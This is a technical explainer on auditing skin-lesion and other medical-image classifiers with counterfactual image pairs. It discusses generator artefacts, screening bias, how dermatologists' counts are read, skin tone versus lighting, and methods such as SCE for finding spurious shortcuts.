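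They also published the results for sixteen randomly chosen faces without removing failures. SCE flipped the predictions reliably, but often by adding masks and textures that no real photograph of a face would contain. Even so, 96.5% of its flips for blond hair carried over in that study. The masks and textures are visible, so they aren't adversarial perturbations as defined here, but they don't correspond to an attribute of real faces either. DiME and ACE flipped the predictions for most of the faces through faint, low-contrast changes.

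SCE also has an advantage in the test. It follows the gradients of a smoothed, distilled copy of the classifier and stops when the original's prediction flips, so it has already used one copy to make its edits before the test tries them on another. This design is legitimate, because SCE is meant to avoid accidents of the original's weights. But a high score is weaker evidence that SCE's edits are meaningful than it would be for a method that used only the original.

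### Filtering and smoothing

One defence is to filter the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model. ACE and SCE add noise to the image, use the diffusion model to remove it, and apply the classifier to the cleaned image. They then work backwards through these steps to find how to change the image. Cleaning removes much of the unstructured detail, so a change that depends on such detail loses its effect on the score. When Bender and colleagues removed the filter from SCE in a test on simple images of squares, the share of flips that carried over fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. The filter is not enough on its own, since ACE has one and did worst on the tissue images. It cannot remove ripples in the score that occur among realistic images.

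Smoothing the classifier counters the ripples by replacing the gradient at one image with an average over similar images. In the formula for the darkness of a mole, averaging the slope over any stretch of 0.04 cancels the ripple and leaves the steady slope of 4, so a method that uses the average will follow the real trend and keep darkening the mole.

Averaging over all similar images would take far too long, so SCE trains a smooth copy of the classifier instead. The copy's training images include blends of two photographs and examples with adversarial perturbations. Without the smooth copy, SCE flipped only 2% of the images in the test on squares. The second, more robust classifier that Ilanchezian and colleagues used serves a similar purpose.

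Smoothing can hide instability in the classifier used on patients, which is the original, unsmoothed one. If a slight difference in lighting can change its prediction for a mole, the classifier is unreliable, but pairs made with a smoothed copy will tend not to show this. An auditor who uses smoothing to find broad trends should test for this kind of instability separately.

Some classifiers already include some smoothing. One of the five in the skin-lesion audit imitates the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. It combines three networks, each of which scores eight mirrored or rotated versions of the photograph, so a perturbation has to change the combined result of 24 evaluations. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that this makes the classifier less sensitive to subtle variations. The risk of invisible flips may therefore differ among the five classifiers, even though their generators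 used identical settings.

### Blobs, lines and lost hair

Generators also leave visible artefacts. DeGrave and colleagues found that the original generator design of Progressive Exaggeration failed to reproduce hairs and drew lines that weren't in the photograph. They switched to a design similar to CycleGAN's, which kept the hairs, and saw no such lines. They still had to exclude images with other artefacts, such as blobs that look like water drops.

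An artefact may have no effect on the score, making it an idle difference like any other. It may also change the score. For example, a blob could resemble a structure that the classifier associates with melanoma. The classifier would then be responding to the blob, but the result would be weak evidence of how it behaves on real photographs, which contain no such blobs.

Two-sided pairs remove some of these problems. The classifier used earlier starts with log-odds of −1, adds 2 for dark pigment and 1 for brown spots, and subtracts 0.5 for hair. Suppose the generator loses the hair in every image it produces, and an auditor gives it a photograph of a dark, hairy mole without spots.

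| Image | Dark pigment | Brown spots | Hair | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Benign version | No | No | No | −1 | 0.27 |
| Malignant version | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 0.88 |

The original is classed as malignant, so the auditor could compare it with the benign version as a one-sided pair. The two images differ in pigment and hair. Because the hair appears only in the malignant image, the auditor would list it as a sign of malignancy, although it lowers the score. In the two-sided pair, neither image has hair. The images differ only in pigment and spots, which both raise the score, so the pair meets the one-direction condition.

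The generator might remove the hair only when it lightens a mole, perhaps because it has to repaint the skin underneath. The malignant version would then keep its hair and score 0.82, and hair would again look like a sign of malignancy. We can't expect adversarial perturbations to cancel, because one that raises the score won't lower it, so the two versions will contain different perturbations.

A distortion shared by both images in a two-sided pair can still change the measured effect of other attributes, even though it is not a difference between the images. In the sign-change classifier described earlier, dark pigment adds 3 to the log-odds on hairless skin but only 1 on hairy skin. If the original photograph shows a hairy arm and both versions have lost the hair, the auditor measures an effect of 3 instead of 1.

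### Screening the pairs

DeGrave and colleagues also checked their images before anyone listed differences. Two dermatologists looked for artefacts in each image whose pair had passed the flip check, and either one could exclude an image. A photograph stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 ordinary clinical photographs, and the researchers used 100 dermoscopic images to roughly match that number. Some artefacts still got through, and when the dermatologists later listed differences, they marked a further 4% of the images as impossible to assess.

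Using the same photographs for every classifier means that if one classifier's pairs show more differences in hair than another's, the reason can't be that its photographs showed hairier patients.

The drawback is a very strict selection. Each photograph leads to ten altered images, two for each classifier, and two people judge each image. If every judgement had an independent 90% chance of being favourable, only 12% of the photographs would pass all twenty, even before excluding those that failed to flip. Real judgements aren't independent, because a photograph that is hard to redraw for one classifier is probably hard for the others. This dependence raises the share that pass, but it also means that certain kinds of photograph are excluded together.

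Photographs with dense hair, for example, may be harder to redraw without artefacts. If 30% of the photographs show hairy skin, and 5% of these pass the screening compared with 20% of the rest, hairy skin would make up only about 10% of the photographs in the study. An attribute that the generator changes only on hairy skin would then appear in the counts about a third as often as it should. The check for flips can also skew the sample. If a lesion is too dark for the generator to flip one classifier's prediction to benign, the photograph is excluded for all five classifiers, so the remaining photographs overrepresent lesions whose predictions are easy to change.

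Screening by eye can also discard genuine evidence. If a classifier responds to something strange, such as a particular pattern of reflections, images that exaggerate it may look faulty, and a dermatologist might reject them. An adversarial perturbation, which flips the prediction without leaving a visible trace, easily passes the same screening. To see which kinds of skin the audit left out, auditors could label a random sample of the rejected photographs for hair, lesion colour and other obvious attributes, and compare it with the photographs that passed.

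## What did an audit of skin-lesion classifiers find, and what do its counts mean?

After the screening, DeGrave and colleagues had 192 photographs, each with a pair for each of the five classifiers, or 960 pairs in all. Two dermatologists each reviewed all the pairs, and the audit's findings are a tally of what they wrote down. They worked in sets of twenty, at about half an hour per set, or roughly 24 hours each.

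### Five classifiers and two kinds of image

The audit covers three academic classifiers and two phone apps that anyone could download. "Clinical" images are ordinary photographs.

| Classifier | Origin | Made for | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | Both kinds | Both kinds |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic | Clinical | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Clinical | Unpublished |
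| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app | Clinical | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Imitation of a competition winner | Dermoscopic | Dermoscopic |

Four of the five classifiers predict melanoma, while DeepDerm predicts malignancy in general. To compare them on one task, the researchers used only images of melanomas and of benign lesions that resemble melanomas. They took 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC, a public archive that contains mostly light skin. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed about 65% of these diagnoses. Another 889 clinical images came from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection drawn from online dermatology atlases, which has more varied skin tones but less reliable diagnoses. The researchers needed ten generators because they audited every classifier on both kinds of image, even when it was made for only one.

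They also measured accuracy on a third collection, 282 clinical images from Stanford with confirmed diagnoses and diverse skin tones. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on it.

The audited versions differ slightly from the ones people use. In the SSCD app, the user draws a box around the lesion and the app stretches the contents into a square, whereas the researchers cropped the centre of the photograph. Scores from the two procedures had a correlation of 0.92. For SIIM-ISIC, the researchers trained three networks to stand in for the winning entry's 90, so they don't present their results as an evaluation of the winning entry itself.

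All five classifiers predate the May 2023 preprint, and ModelDerm predates it by about five years. A later version of ModelDerm won approval for use in Europe, but its developers declined to share it because they planned to commercialise it. The audit therefore can't show whether the approved version relies on the same attributes. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) reports that the US regulator had not approved any image-based classifier for dermatology by February 2024. To learn what a newer classifier uses, an auditor would have to train new generators for it and find dermatologists to read the new pairs.

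### How the dermatologists recorded differences

For each pair, the dermatologists chose the image that looked more likely to be a melanoma. They then listed every attribute that differed and said which image had more of each.

For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist typed attributes in their own words. The team then grouped these descriptions into a menu. For example, "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" both became "prominence of skin grooves". The dermatologists used the menu for the remaining pairs but could still type in new attributes. The menu kept most answers uniform enough to count.

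The software hid which image the classifier had called malignant, placed the two images left and right at random, and mixed pairs from different classifiers together. Otherwise, a dermatologist who knew which image the classifier had called malignant might have looked harder for dark pigment in it.

Both readers were among the study's co-authors and knew its purpose, which could still have biased their notes. Asking them which image looked more like a melanoma may also have led them to notice the attributes that supported their answer. If so, the notes would overrepresent the signs in dermatology textbooks and underrepresent changes with no medical meaning, which an audit for shortcuts most needs to find.

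### What they found

Darker pigment in the lesion was the attribute the dermatologists noted most often for every classifier, on both kinds of image. They noted it in most pairs, typically in the malignant version. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, where the darker pigment was typically in the benign version. ModelDerm had never trained on dermoscopic images and was the least accurate of the five classifiers on them. This reversal is fairly convincing evidence that the dermatologists were recording what they saw, because a dermatologist who expects dark pigment to indicate malignancy would not have guessed it.

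Other common differences matched dermatologists' criteria. For all five classifiers, the malignant version typically had more colours in the lesion. For DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, atypical pigment networks appeared in the malignant versions of dermoscopic images. SIIM-ISIC's pairs most often differed in a blue-white veil, a hazy film over the lesion that dermatologists associate with melanoma.

Attributes of the surrounding skin were much less consistent.

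| Attribute of the surrounding skin | Version in which it tended to appear |
|---|---|
| Pinker skin | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
| Brown spots | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Hair | Benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones |
| Prominent skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others |
| Redness | Varied with the classifier and the kind of image |
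| Darker skin | Malignant in clinical images |

Pinker skin reached its highest frequency, 42%, in SIIM-ISIC's dermoscopic pairs. Darker skin was the second most frequent difference overall in the clinical pairs.

Pinker skin pushes the predictions of DeepDerm and Scanoma in opposite directions, which suggests that at least one of them learned its response from an accidental pattern in its training images. If pinker skin were a real sign of melanoma, we would expect accurate classifiers to treat it the same way.

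The abstract of the journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, reports the same overall result in firmer language. It calls background skin texture and colour balance "undesirable", whereas the preprint called such features "potentially undesirable". According to the preprint, three classifiers "base their decisions in part on atypical pigment networks", but DeGrave wrote more cautiously in his thesis that their pairs "displayed" such networks. The thesis wording describes what the dermatologists observed and leaves reliance as a further inference. This fits the evidence better because nobody could change a pigment network on its own.

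### Why a count is not an effect size

DeGrave and colleagues warn that an attribute's frequency depends on how many images the attribute is relevant to, which changes the generator tends to make, how sensitive the classifier is, and how easily a person notices the change. The frequencies are therefore not a reliable ranking of how much each attribute matters.

As a rough model, we can multiply three of these together. The figures below are invented.

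| Attribute | Effect on log-odds | Images where it is relevant | Generator changes it | Reader notices it | Resulting frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment | 1.0 | 100% | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Hair | 1.0 | 30% | 70% | 90% | 19% |
| Pigment network | 2.0 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Pigment and hair have equal effects, but the dermatologists would note pigment more than three times as often because every lesion has some colour and most photographs show no hair. The pigment network has twice the effect of either, but they would note it least often.

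In this model, the classifier's sensitivity to an attribute has two opposing effects. A generator is more likely to change an attribute if the classifier responds to it strongly, but a smaller change is then enough. The audit's target scores were 0.05 for the benign version and 0.95 for the malignant one, a gap of about 5.9 in log-odds. If each extra level of darkness (out of 256) adds 0.1 to a classifier's log-odds, the generator must darken the lesion by 59 levels to cross that gap with pigment alone, compared with 12 levels if each adds 0.5. The dermatologists are more likely to notice the larger change, so the less sensitive classifier could have the higher count.

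In the audit, SIIM-ISIC had the highest frequency for pinker skin, but DeepDerm's score changed the most when the researchers tinted photographs directly.

The attributes shown also depend on how the researchers ranked them. For their main figure, they combined the ranks from all five classifiers to choose ten attributes for each kind of image, which favours attributes that many classifiers share. Skin grooves, which stood out for only two classifiers on dermoscopic images, appear in the supplementary results instead. For a developer interested in one product, that product's own list is therefore a better starting point.

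### The two-to-one rule

For each attribute, the researchers counted how often it was greater in the malignant version and how often it was greater in the benign one. If one count was more than twice the other, they recorded that direction as the attribute's main one. Otherwise they recorded no main direction. They chose the factor of two to avoid emphasising small differences.

The rule works well for attributes with many notes and badly for those with few. Suppose an attribute has no real tendency either way, so each note is like a fair coin toss. The chance that the rule still assigns it a direction is as follows:

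| Times noted | Chance of a false direction |
|---|---|
| 4 | 63% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 30 | 4% |

With 100 dermoscopic pairs and two dermatologists, each classifier has about 200 readings, so ten notes correspond to a frequency of 5%. A direction based on so few notes means little. The table also understates the chance of a false direction, because both dermatologists looked at the same pairs. If the thirty notes in the last row came from fifteen pairs that both had marked, that chance would be about 12% instead of 4%. Chance does not plausibly explain the direction for darker pigment, which was noted in most pairs.

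The rule can also assign an attribute a direction when a substantial minority of pairs show the opposite effect. With 60 notes for malignant and 29 for benign, the rule assigns "malignant", although about a third of the notes are for benign. The sign-change classifier described earlier could produce a split like this for hair.

The rule also affects how prominent an attribute looks in the main figure, which has a square for each attribute and classifier. The size of the square reflects only the notes in the main direction, or the average of the two directions if there is no main one. For example, if dermatologists note two attributes in 40% of readings each, the first 30% towards malignant and 10% towards benign and the second 20% each way, the first gets a square for 30% and the second a square for 20%.

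No threshold can correct for a biased generator, because the notes could all record the same direction for a difference that doesn't affect the classifier's prediction, such as an added ruler.

### How reliably people read the pairs

Each frequency is an average over two dermatologists, so 40% could mean that both noted an attribute in 40% of pairs or that one noted it in 60% and the other in 20%. DeGrave reports that the two typically agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction, but that their frequencies were not consistent. He concludes that fine comparisons of the extent of an effect are probably not meaningful. For example, if skin grooves are noted in 20% of one classifier's pairs and 25% of another's, the gap may not reflect a difference between the classifiers.

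The researchers also compared the dermatologists' choice of the more suspicious image with the classifier's. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, which is about one half when the malignant image is equally likely to be on either side. Kappa would be 0.6 if a dermatologist agreed with the classifier on 80% of pairs, and −0.4 if they agreed on 30%.

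Kappa was generally positive, but it was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, as expected from its reversed response to pigment. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were more accurate. The changes that raise a classifier's score can therefore look medically sensible even when its diagnoses are often wrong. This may be because the classifier responds to the right attributes but gives them the wrong weights.

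The studies of human readers described earlier measured different things. Singla and colleagues' radiology residents felt they understood a classifier better after seeing counterfactual X-rays, but a misleading pair can also give people that feeling. Their crowd workers barely agreed on what had changed in a face. The StylEx participants did much better, but they watched a single coordinate vary, whereas each of the dermatologists' pairs could contain many differences, and it was unknown how many.

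A direct test would give the dermatologists pairs from a classifier whose workings are known. Auditors could build one that responds only to pigment and hair, make pairs for it, and mix them with the pairs from the audited classifiers. The share of these added pairs in which the dermatologists failed to note hair would estimate how often they miss it. The share in which they noted attributes the classifier doesn't use would estimate how often the generator and the dermatologists together produce a false finding.

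### From a visible change to a name

The generator changes pixels, and a person then describes the change in words. That description can be wrong even if the change did affect the classifier's score.

The audit shows that the same attribute can be named in different ways. The preprint describes the benign versions of some Scanoma and ModelDerm pairs as having more textured skin, such as skin grooves. The thesis calls this attribute "reticulation", meaning a net-like pattern. The two names suggest different explanations to a developer, since skin grooves might reflect age or the part of the body, while a net-like pattern could equally come from pigment.

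In another case, the preprint and the thesis explain the same pair of images differently. The original was a melanoma that ModelDerm classed as benign, and its malignant version had more redness. The preprint compares this redness to the "strawberry pattern" of actinic keratosis, a premalignant condition of sun-damaged skin. The thesis drops the comparison and says only that the redness doesn't match the pink rim that sometimes surrounds a melanoma. It adds that the original may have had too few colours for a malignant prediction.

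The counts also depend on how the free-text notes are sorted into categories. DeGrave acknowledges that there is no single correct way to do this and that other experts might have chosen finer or coarser categories. If a team split an attribute noted in 40% of pairs into two that rarely occurred together, each might appear in about 20% of pairs and rank much lower. Dermoscopy experts might also focus on the classic patterns they are trained to recognise.

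Calling an attribute a shortcut also requires knowledge about the disease. For example, the preprint lists brown spots among attributes of debatable relevance, but the thesis cites a later study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles. If that finding holds up, a classifier that uses brown spots may be using a weak but real sign of melanoma, although it might still do worse on patients whose skin shows sun damage for other reasons.

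Explanations of how a classifier came to use an attribute are weaker still. Stanford HAI quotes Roxana Daneshjou, one of the two dermatologists, suggesting that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, so the classifier learned to associate hair with melanoma. This could explain the clinical pairs in which hair appeared in the malignant version. But in dermoscopic images hair typically appeared in the benign version, and the same kind of explanation would need more of the benign lesions to be on hairy skin. Where the developers have published the training set, counting the hairy photographs in each class would test either explanation.

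### Darker skin or a darker photograph

The naming problem matters most for skin tone. In clinical images, the skin around the lesion was often darker in the malignant version, most noticeably for SIIM-ISIC. If this means the classifiers treat dark skin as a sign of malignancy, they could give many dark-skinned patients false alarms.

But the darkening didn't always look like a change of skin tone. Sometimes only the skin at the edge of the lesion was darker, which in effect made the lesion larger. Sometimes the darkening followed a shadow. In other pairs it spread evenly over the skin and could represent skin tone, lighting or the camera's exposure setting.

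The ambiguity comes from how a photograph forms. Ignoring colour and the camera's own processing, the brightness of a pixel is roughly

$$\text{brightness} = \text{light} \times \text{reflectance}$$

where reflectance is the share of the light that the surface sends back. Skin that reflects 60% of the light under a lamp of strength 50 has a brightness of 30. Skin that reflects 30% under a lamp of strength 100 also has a brightness of 30. A patch of skin in a photograph therefore can't show by itself which of the two has changed.

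Other objects in the picture might help an auditor tell a change in lighting from a change in skin tone. Halving the lamp's strength would make a white ruler beside the lesion half as bright, but changing the skin tone would leave the ruler as it was. However, the generator won't necessarily get such clues right. It learned from photographs in which skin tone, lighting and camera settings may vary together. DeGrave and colleagues say that it may have entangled them, so their pairs can't distinguish a change in one from a change in another.

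The auditors tried to separate the effects by changing the brightness of clinical photographs. DeGrave describes three methods: multiplying the light intensity of every pixel, adding a fixed amount to a measure of perceived lightness, and multiplying lightness in a newer colour system. The conclusions varied considerably with the method. One likely reason is that the methods darken an image differently. Multiplying every value by 0.8 takes 20 units from a pixel at 100 but only 4 from a pixel at 20, so it reduces the contrast between light skin and a dark mole, whereas subtracting a fixed amount preserves it. Even a consistent result would have shown only how the classifiers respond to brightness, since darkening the whole photograph also darkens the lesion.

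Either explanation would be concerning. A classifier that responds to skin tone itself could score the same lesion higher on darker skin. One that responds to exposure or colour balance could still disadvantage dark-skinned patients, because manufacturers have often tuned cameras to reproduce light skin accurately. The remedies differ, though. Adding more photographs of dark skin to the training data might help with a direct response to skin tone, while a response to exposure calls for standardised photography or training on images with varied lighting.

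The preprint of the audit says that SIIM-ISIC was trained only on images of light skin and that all five classifiers were sensitive to darker surrounding skin. The thesis version leaves out both statements and calls for further studies to verify the link between skin tone and variations in how photographs are taken. The evidence so far shows a risk that developers should test for, but doesn't establish that any of the five classifiers responds to skin tone.

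### Attributes as hypotheses

In *Explaining counterfactual images*, a 2023 journal commentary on the audit, Lang, Traynis and Liu credit the physicians' expertise with making such audits easier. All three also worked on the 2024 StylEx study of eye photographs and chest X-rays in *eBioMedicine*, in which a broader panel did the interpretation. In that study, Lang and Cole-Lewis examined classifiers for eight tasks. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5.

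| Images | What the classifier predicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.87 |
| Outer eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar | 0.70 |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.94 |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.71 |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 |

The researchers aimed for classifiers with an AUC above about 0.8, so that the attributes would reflect real information about the condition. Four of the eight classifiers fall below that, two of them by a wide margin. The attributes for blood sugar and smoking may describe those classifiers accurately but reveal little about the conditions.

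StylEx changes one coordinate at a time, and the researchers ranked coordinates by the share of images in which the change moved the prediction by more than 0.15. That share is much closer to an effect size than the skin-lesion counts are, because it measures the classifier's response and doesn't depend on whether anyone notices the change. It still depends on how large a change the researchers make and how many images allow a change that large. They also discarded coordinates that moved the prediction in opposite directions, whereas the dermatologists' tally could record an attribute as having no main direction.

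People became involved only after this ranking, when a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists watched each attribute increase and decrease, described what they saw, and proposed reasons why it might help the classifier. Some attributes, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart, were what any specialist would expect, and these served as a check on the method. Others, such as the eyeliner, suggested biases in the data.

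Lang and Cole-Lewis present the panel's explanations as hypotheses and say that the study doesn't establish causes. That caution applies to the link between an attribute and a condition. Eyeliner doesn't lower haemoglobin, but adding it to a photograph can still change the classifier's output. The edited images are direct evidence for this narrower causal claim about the classifier alone, provided that the coordinate changes only the eyeliner.

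The panel's reasoning about blood sugar shows why its explanations need separate tests. The classifier predicted a lower chance of poorly controlled blood sugar when the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris that tends to come with age, was thicker. This was surprising because blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel suggested that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were unusually healthy. That may be right, but age would also have explained the opposite result, so the explanation's plausibility is weak evidence for it. Comparing the blood sugar of older and younger patients in the programme would be a better test.

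This panel also had trouble naming attributes. One chest X-ray attribute made the image darker and raised the predicted chance of an abnormality. The paper's abstract calls it underexposure, but the results section calls it overexposure. A darker image usually means too little exposure in an ordinary photograph but too much in an X-ray, which may explain the two names. To correct the problem, a hospital would need to know whether to raise or lower the exposure.

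## What does it show when an attribute never appears in the pairs?

DeGrave and colleagues name ruler markings and dark corners among the artefacts of dermoscopic images that a classifier could learn from, but neither appears in the findings they describe. This doesn't show that the five classifiers ignore rulers unless the audit would probably have shown rulers if a classifier had used them.

Let $d$ be the probability that the pairs show an attribute on which the classifier relies. To keep things simple, assume that they never show an attribute it ignores, and that before the audit the chance of reliance is even. If the attribute then fails to appear, the chance of reliance becomes

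$$\frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

If $d = 0.95$, an attribute's absence from the pairs lowers the chance that the classifier uses it from 50% to 5%, but if $d = 0.3$, the chance falls only to 41%. The skin-lesion audit has no estimate of $d$ for any attribute. Its red-dot experiment tested for the opposite error, in which an attribute appears in the pairs but the classifier does not use it.

### What a generator leaves out

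If a generator can't draw an attribute, its image pairs can't show whether the classifier uses that attribute. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared 10,000 images from each of several GANs with 10,000 real photographs. They used a second network to label every pixel as one of 336 types of object, then compared the totals. A GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture.

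A GAN that struggles with people can leave them out rather than draw them badly. Bau and colleagues took real photographs that contained people and searched for the closest image the later layers of the generator could produce. Large figures were missing from the results. The generated scenes still looked good on average, so an auditor couldn't have found the gap by looking for poor images.

*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes one of several proposed reasons why a generator may leave out an attribute. GAN training tends to penalise a generator heavily for producing images unlike any real one, but only mildly for never producing some kind of real image. If 10% of real photographs contain a ruler and the generator never draws one, an ideal discriminator lowers the rating of its ruler-free images by $\ln(1/0.9) = 0.11$. It would lower the rating of an image containing a ruler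 unlike any real one by far more.

Unlike the GANs that Bau and colleagues studied, which start from random numbers, the skin-lesion generators start from a photograph. They should omit less, because they can copy a ruler that is already there and their training rewards any change that helps reach the target score. But the original Progressive Exaggeration design lost hairs that were in the photographs, and hair missing from both images of a two-sided pair can't appear as a difference. This keeps the auditor from wrongly blaming hair, but the auditor would also miss hair's effect if the classifier did use it.

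Auditors could use the counting method to compare how often an attribute occurs in the real photographs and the generated versions. If 10% of the photographs show a ruler but only 1% of the generated images do, the lack of ruler differences between pairs is very weak evidence about whether the classifier uses rulers. Equal percentages would be less informative, since a generator might copy existing rulers without being able to add or remove one.

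### The price of a change

Even a generator that can draw an attribute may leave it unchanged. Because of the reconstruction penalty, training favors a change only if it improves the score by more than the penalty for undoing it imperfectly.

The figures below are invented, and ignore the discriminator. The cost is the restoration error multiplied by the weight of the penalty.

| Change | Benefit from the score | Restoration error | Cost at weight 100 | Cost at weight 3 |
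|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment | 0.44 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| Less hair | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.15 |

At a weight of 100, the generator changes neither attribute. At 3, it changes the pigment but not the hair. It would change the hair only at a weight below 2, although the classifier responds to hair at every weight.

DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight gradually and stopped at 3, once the differences were perceptible. That procedure ensures that people can see some of the attributes a classifier uses, but not necessarily all of them, because the attributes that change the prediction most relative to the penalty they incur appear first. This may partly explain why darker pigment was the most frequent finding for every classifier.

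All ten generators used the same weight, which makes the classifiers easier to compare. But the weight at which an attribute appears depends on how strongly the classifier responds to it. If two classifiers both rely on hair, but one relies on it slightly less, hair could appear in only the other's pairs at a weight of 3. Repeating part of the audit at several lower weights would show whether more attributes appear, though some of the new differences might be idle.

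The form of the penalty also matters. A generator can easily reverse an even pink tint by shifting every pixel back by about the same amount. Restoring a hundred erased hairs is harder, because each must return to its own place. A restoration penalty should therefore discourage removing hair more than changing the tint. Many other methods penalise each pixel's difference from the original, which has roughly the opposite effect, because a tint changes the whole picture while altering a few hairs changes only a small part of it.

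### How one route across the threshold hides another

A search for the smallest change can miss an attribute that the generator draws perfectly well. Take a classifier that responds to the darkness of a mole and the pinkness of the photograph, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{log-odds} = -2 + 4(\text{dark}) + 3(\text{pink})$$

A photograph with neither dark pigment in the mole nor a pink tint scores 0.12. Darkening the mole by 0.5 brings the score to the threshold, and so does making the photograph pinker by 0.67. Any mixture of the two requires a total change of more than 0.5, so a search that minimises the total will only darken the mole. The auditor will never see the tint change, although tint has three quarters of the effect of pigment. Adding photographs won't reveal this effect if their moles can all be darkened enough to reach the threshold.

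With straight-line distance, which adds up the squares of the changes, the search would darken the mole by 0.32 and raise the pinkness by 0.24, so the auditor would see both attributes change. But this result assumes equal changes in the two attributes add the same amount to the distance.

If the method measures distance over pixels, a change that covers a larger area counts as a larger distance. Suppose the mole fills 5% of the picture while the tint affects all of it, and the effect of the tint rises from 3 to 8, twice that of pigment. The smallest change that reaches the threshold, measured by straight-line distance, now darkens the mole by 0.42 and raises the pinkness by 0.04. Few people would notice such a slight tint, so the auditor would record only pigment, the attribute with the weaker effect.

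### A classifier known to use the background

To measure how often this failure happens, researchers need a classifier whose most important attribute they already know. Bender and colleagues built one with simple images of a small square on a plain background. The images vary only in the square's brightness, its horizontal and vertical position, and the background's brightness. The correct class depends on the square's brightness. But in the training images, the background's brightness usually goes with the class, and the background covers far more pixels than the square, so the classifier learns to use the background.

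In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained their own classifier on such images and plotted its predictions for every combination of the two brightnesses. When the background matched the class in 98% of the training images, the predictions split almost exactly by background brightness. The classifier got 51% right, about the same as guessing, on test images in which the link between background and class no longer held.

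Bender and colleagues then asked whether the counterfactual images for their own classifier revealed the background. Their measure, the dominant rate, compares two frequencies:

$$\text{dominant rate} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the more important attribute outweighs its competitor in the classifier's decisions, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often that attribute changes in the counterfactual images. The measure is 100% when the two rates are equal, and it can exceed 100% if $R_{\text{actual}}$ is higher. It counts only images whose predictions the method flipped.

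The table includes the same measure for the tissue images and the faces with a planted tag described earlier (for the ResNet-18 classifier).

| Method | Squares flipped | Dominant rate, squares | Dominant rate, tissue | Dominant rate, tagged faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7% | 12.8% | 70.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 74.7% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4% | 64.5% | 86.6% |
| SCE | 100% | 103.9% | 64.8% | 81.7% |

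DiME's result is the most worrying. In a thousand attempts it would produce about 319 flips, none of them by changing the background. An auditor might reasonably consider 319 pairs enough evidence, and would then wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the background, the attribute it depends on most. ACE would produce only 34 flips, at most about 12 of them by changing the background, but the auditor would at least see from so low a yield that something had gone wrong.

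The ranking changes from task to task, as it did in the test on a second classifier. FastDiME almost never found the background of the squares, but it did about as well as SCE on tissue and better on the tagged faces. SCE's designers ran these comparisons, so an independent replication would be valuable, particularly for the squares, where their method has a large lead.

The evidence doesn't support the penalty on changed pixels as the main reason other methods fail to change the background, even though the background covers most of the picture. SCE also penalises changed pixels and resets parts of the image to their original values, yet its dominant rate was 103.9%. When Bender and colleagues removed both mechanisms, SCE still flipped every image, but the rate fell to 25.8%. Without the smoothing, which SCE needs to flip more than a handful of images, the rate was zero. They argue that the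 other methods get stuck on flat stretches or small ripples in the score, and so never reach the large change of background that would flip the prediction.

### Asking for a different answer

Repeating a search from a different random start may lead to the same attribute. Bender and colleagues therefore make SCE look for a different change each time. It records the direction of each change and blocks later counterfactual images from following it, both in the pixels and in the diffusion model's internal representation. In their illustration, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first altered image removes the bow tie, the second has to keep it and remove something else, such as the hat.

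They measure the result by making two counterfactual images from each original and comparing the attributes that changed:

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

$\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ list how much each attribute changed in the two images. For the classifier that uses pigment and tint, darkening the mole twice gives a diversity of 0, while darkening it once and then making the photograph pinker gives 1. On the squares, SCE reached a diversity of 95.5%, and the other three methods reached at most 1.6%. Without the blocking mechanism, SCE's diversity was only 7.4%, although its dominant rate was still 90.5%. Blocking therefore helped SCE find a second attribute but did little to help it find the most important one.

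Testing a second attribute can change the conclusion about a classifier. Bender and colleagues show that a blond-hair classifier changed its prediction for some faces when the hair changed colour, and for others when the face gained or lost features typical of men or women. An auditor who saw only the hair changes would have found nothing wrong. These examples were selected, so they give no estimate of how often gendered features matter, but they show that an auditor who stops at a plausible first explanation can miss a shortcut.

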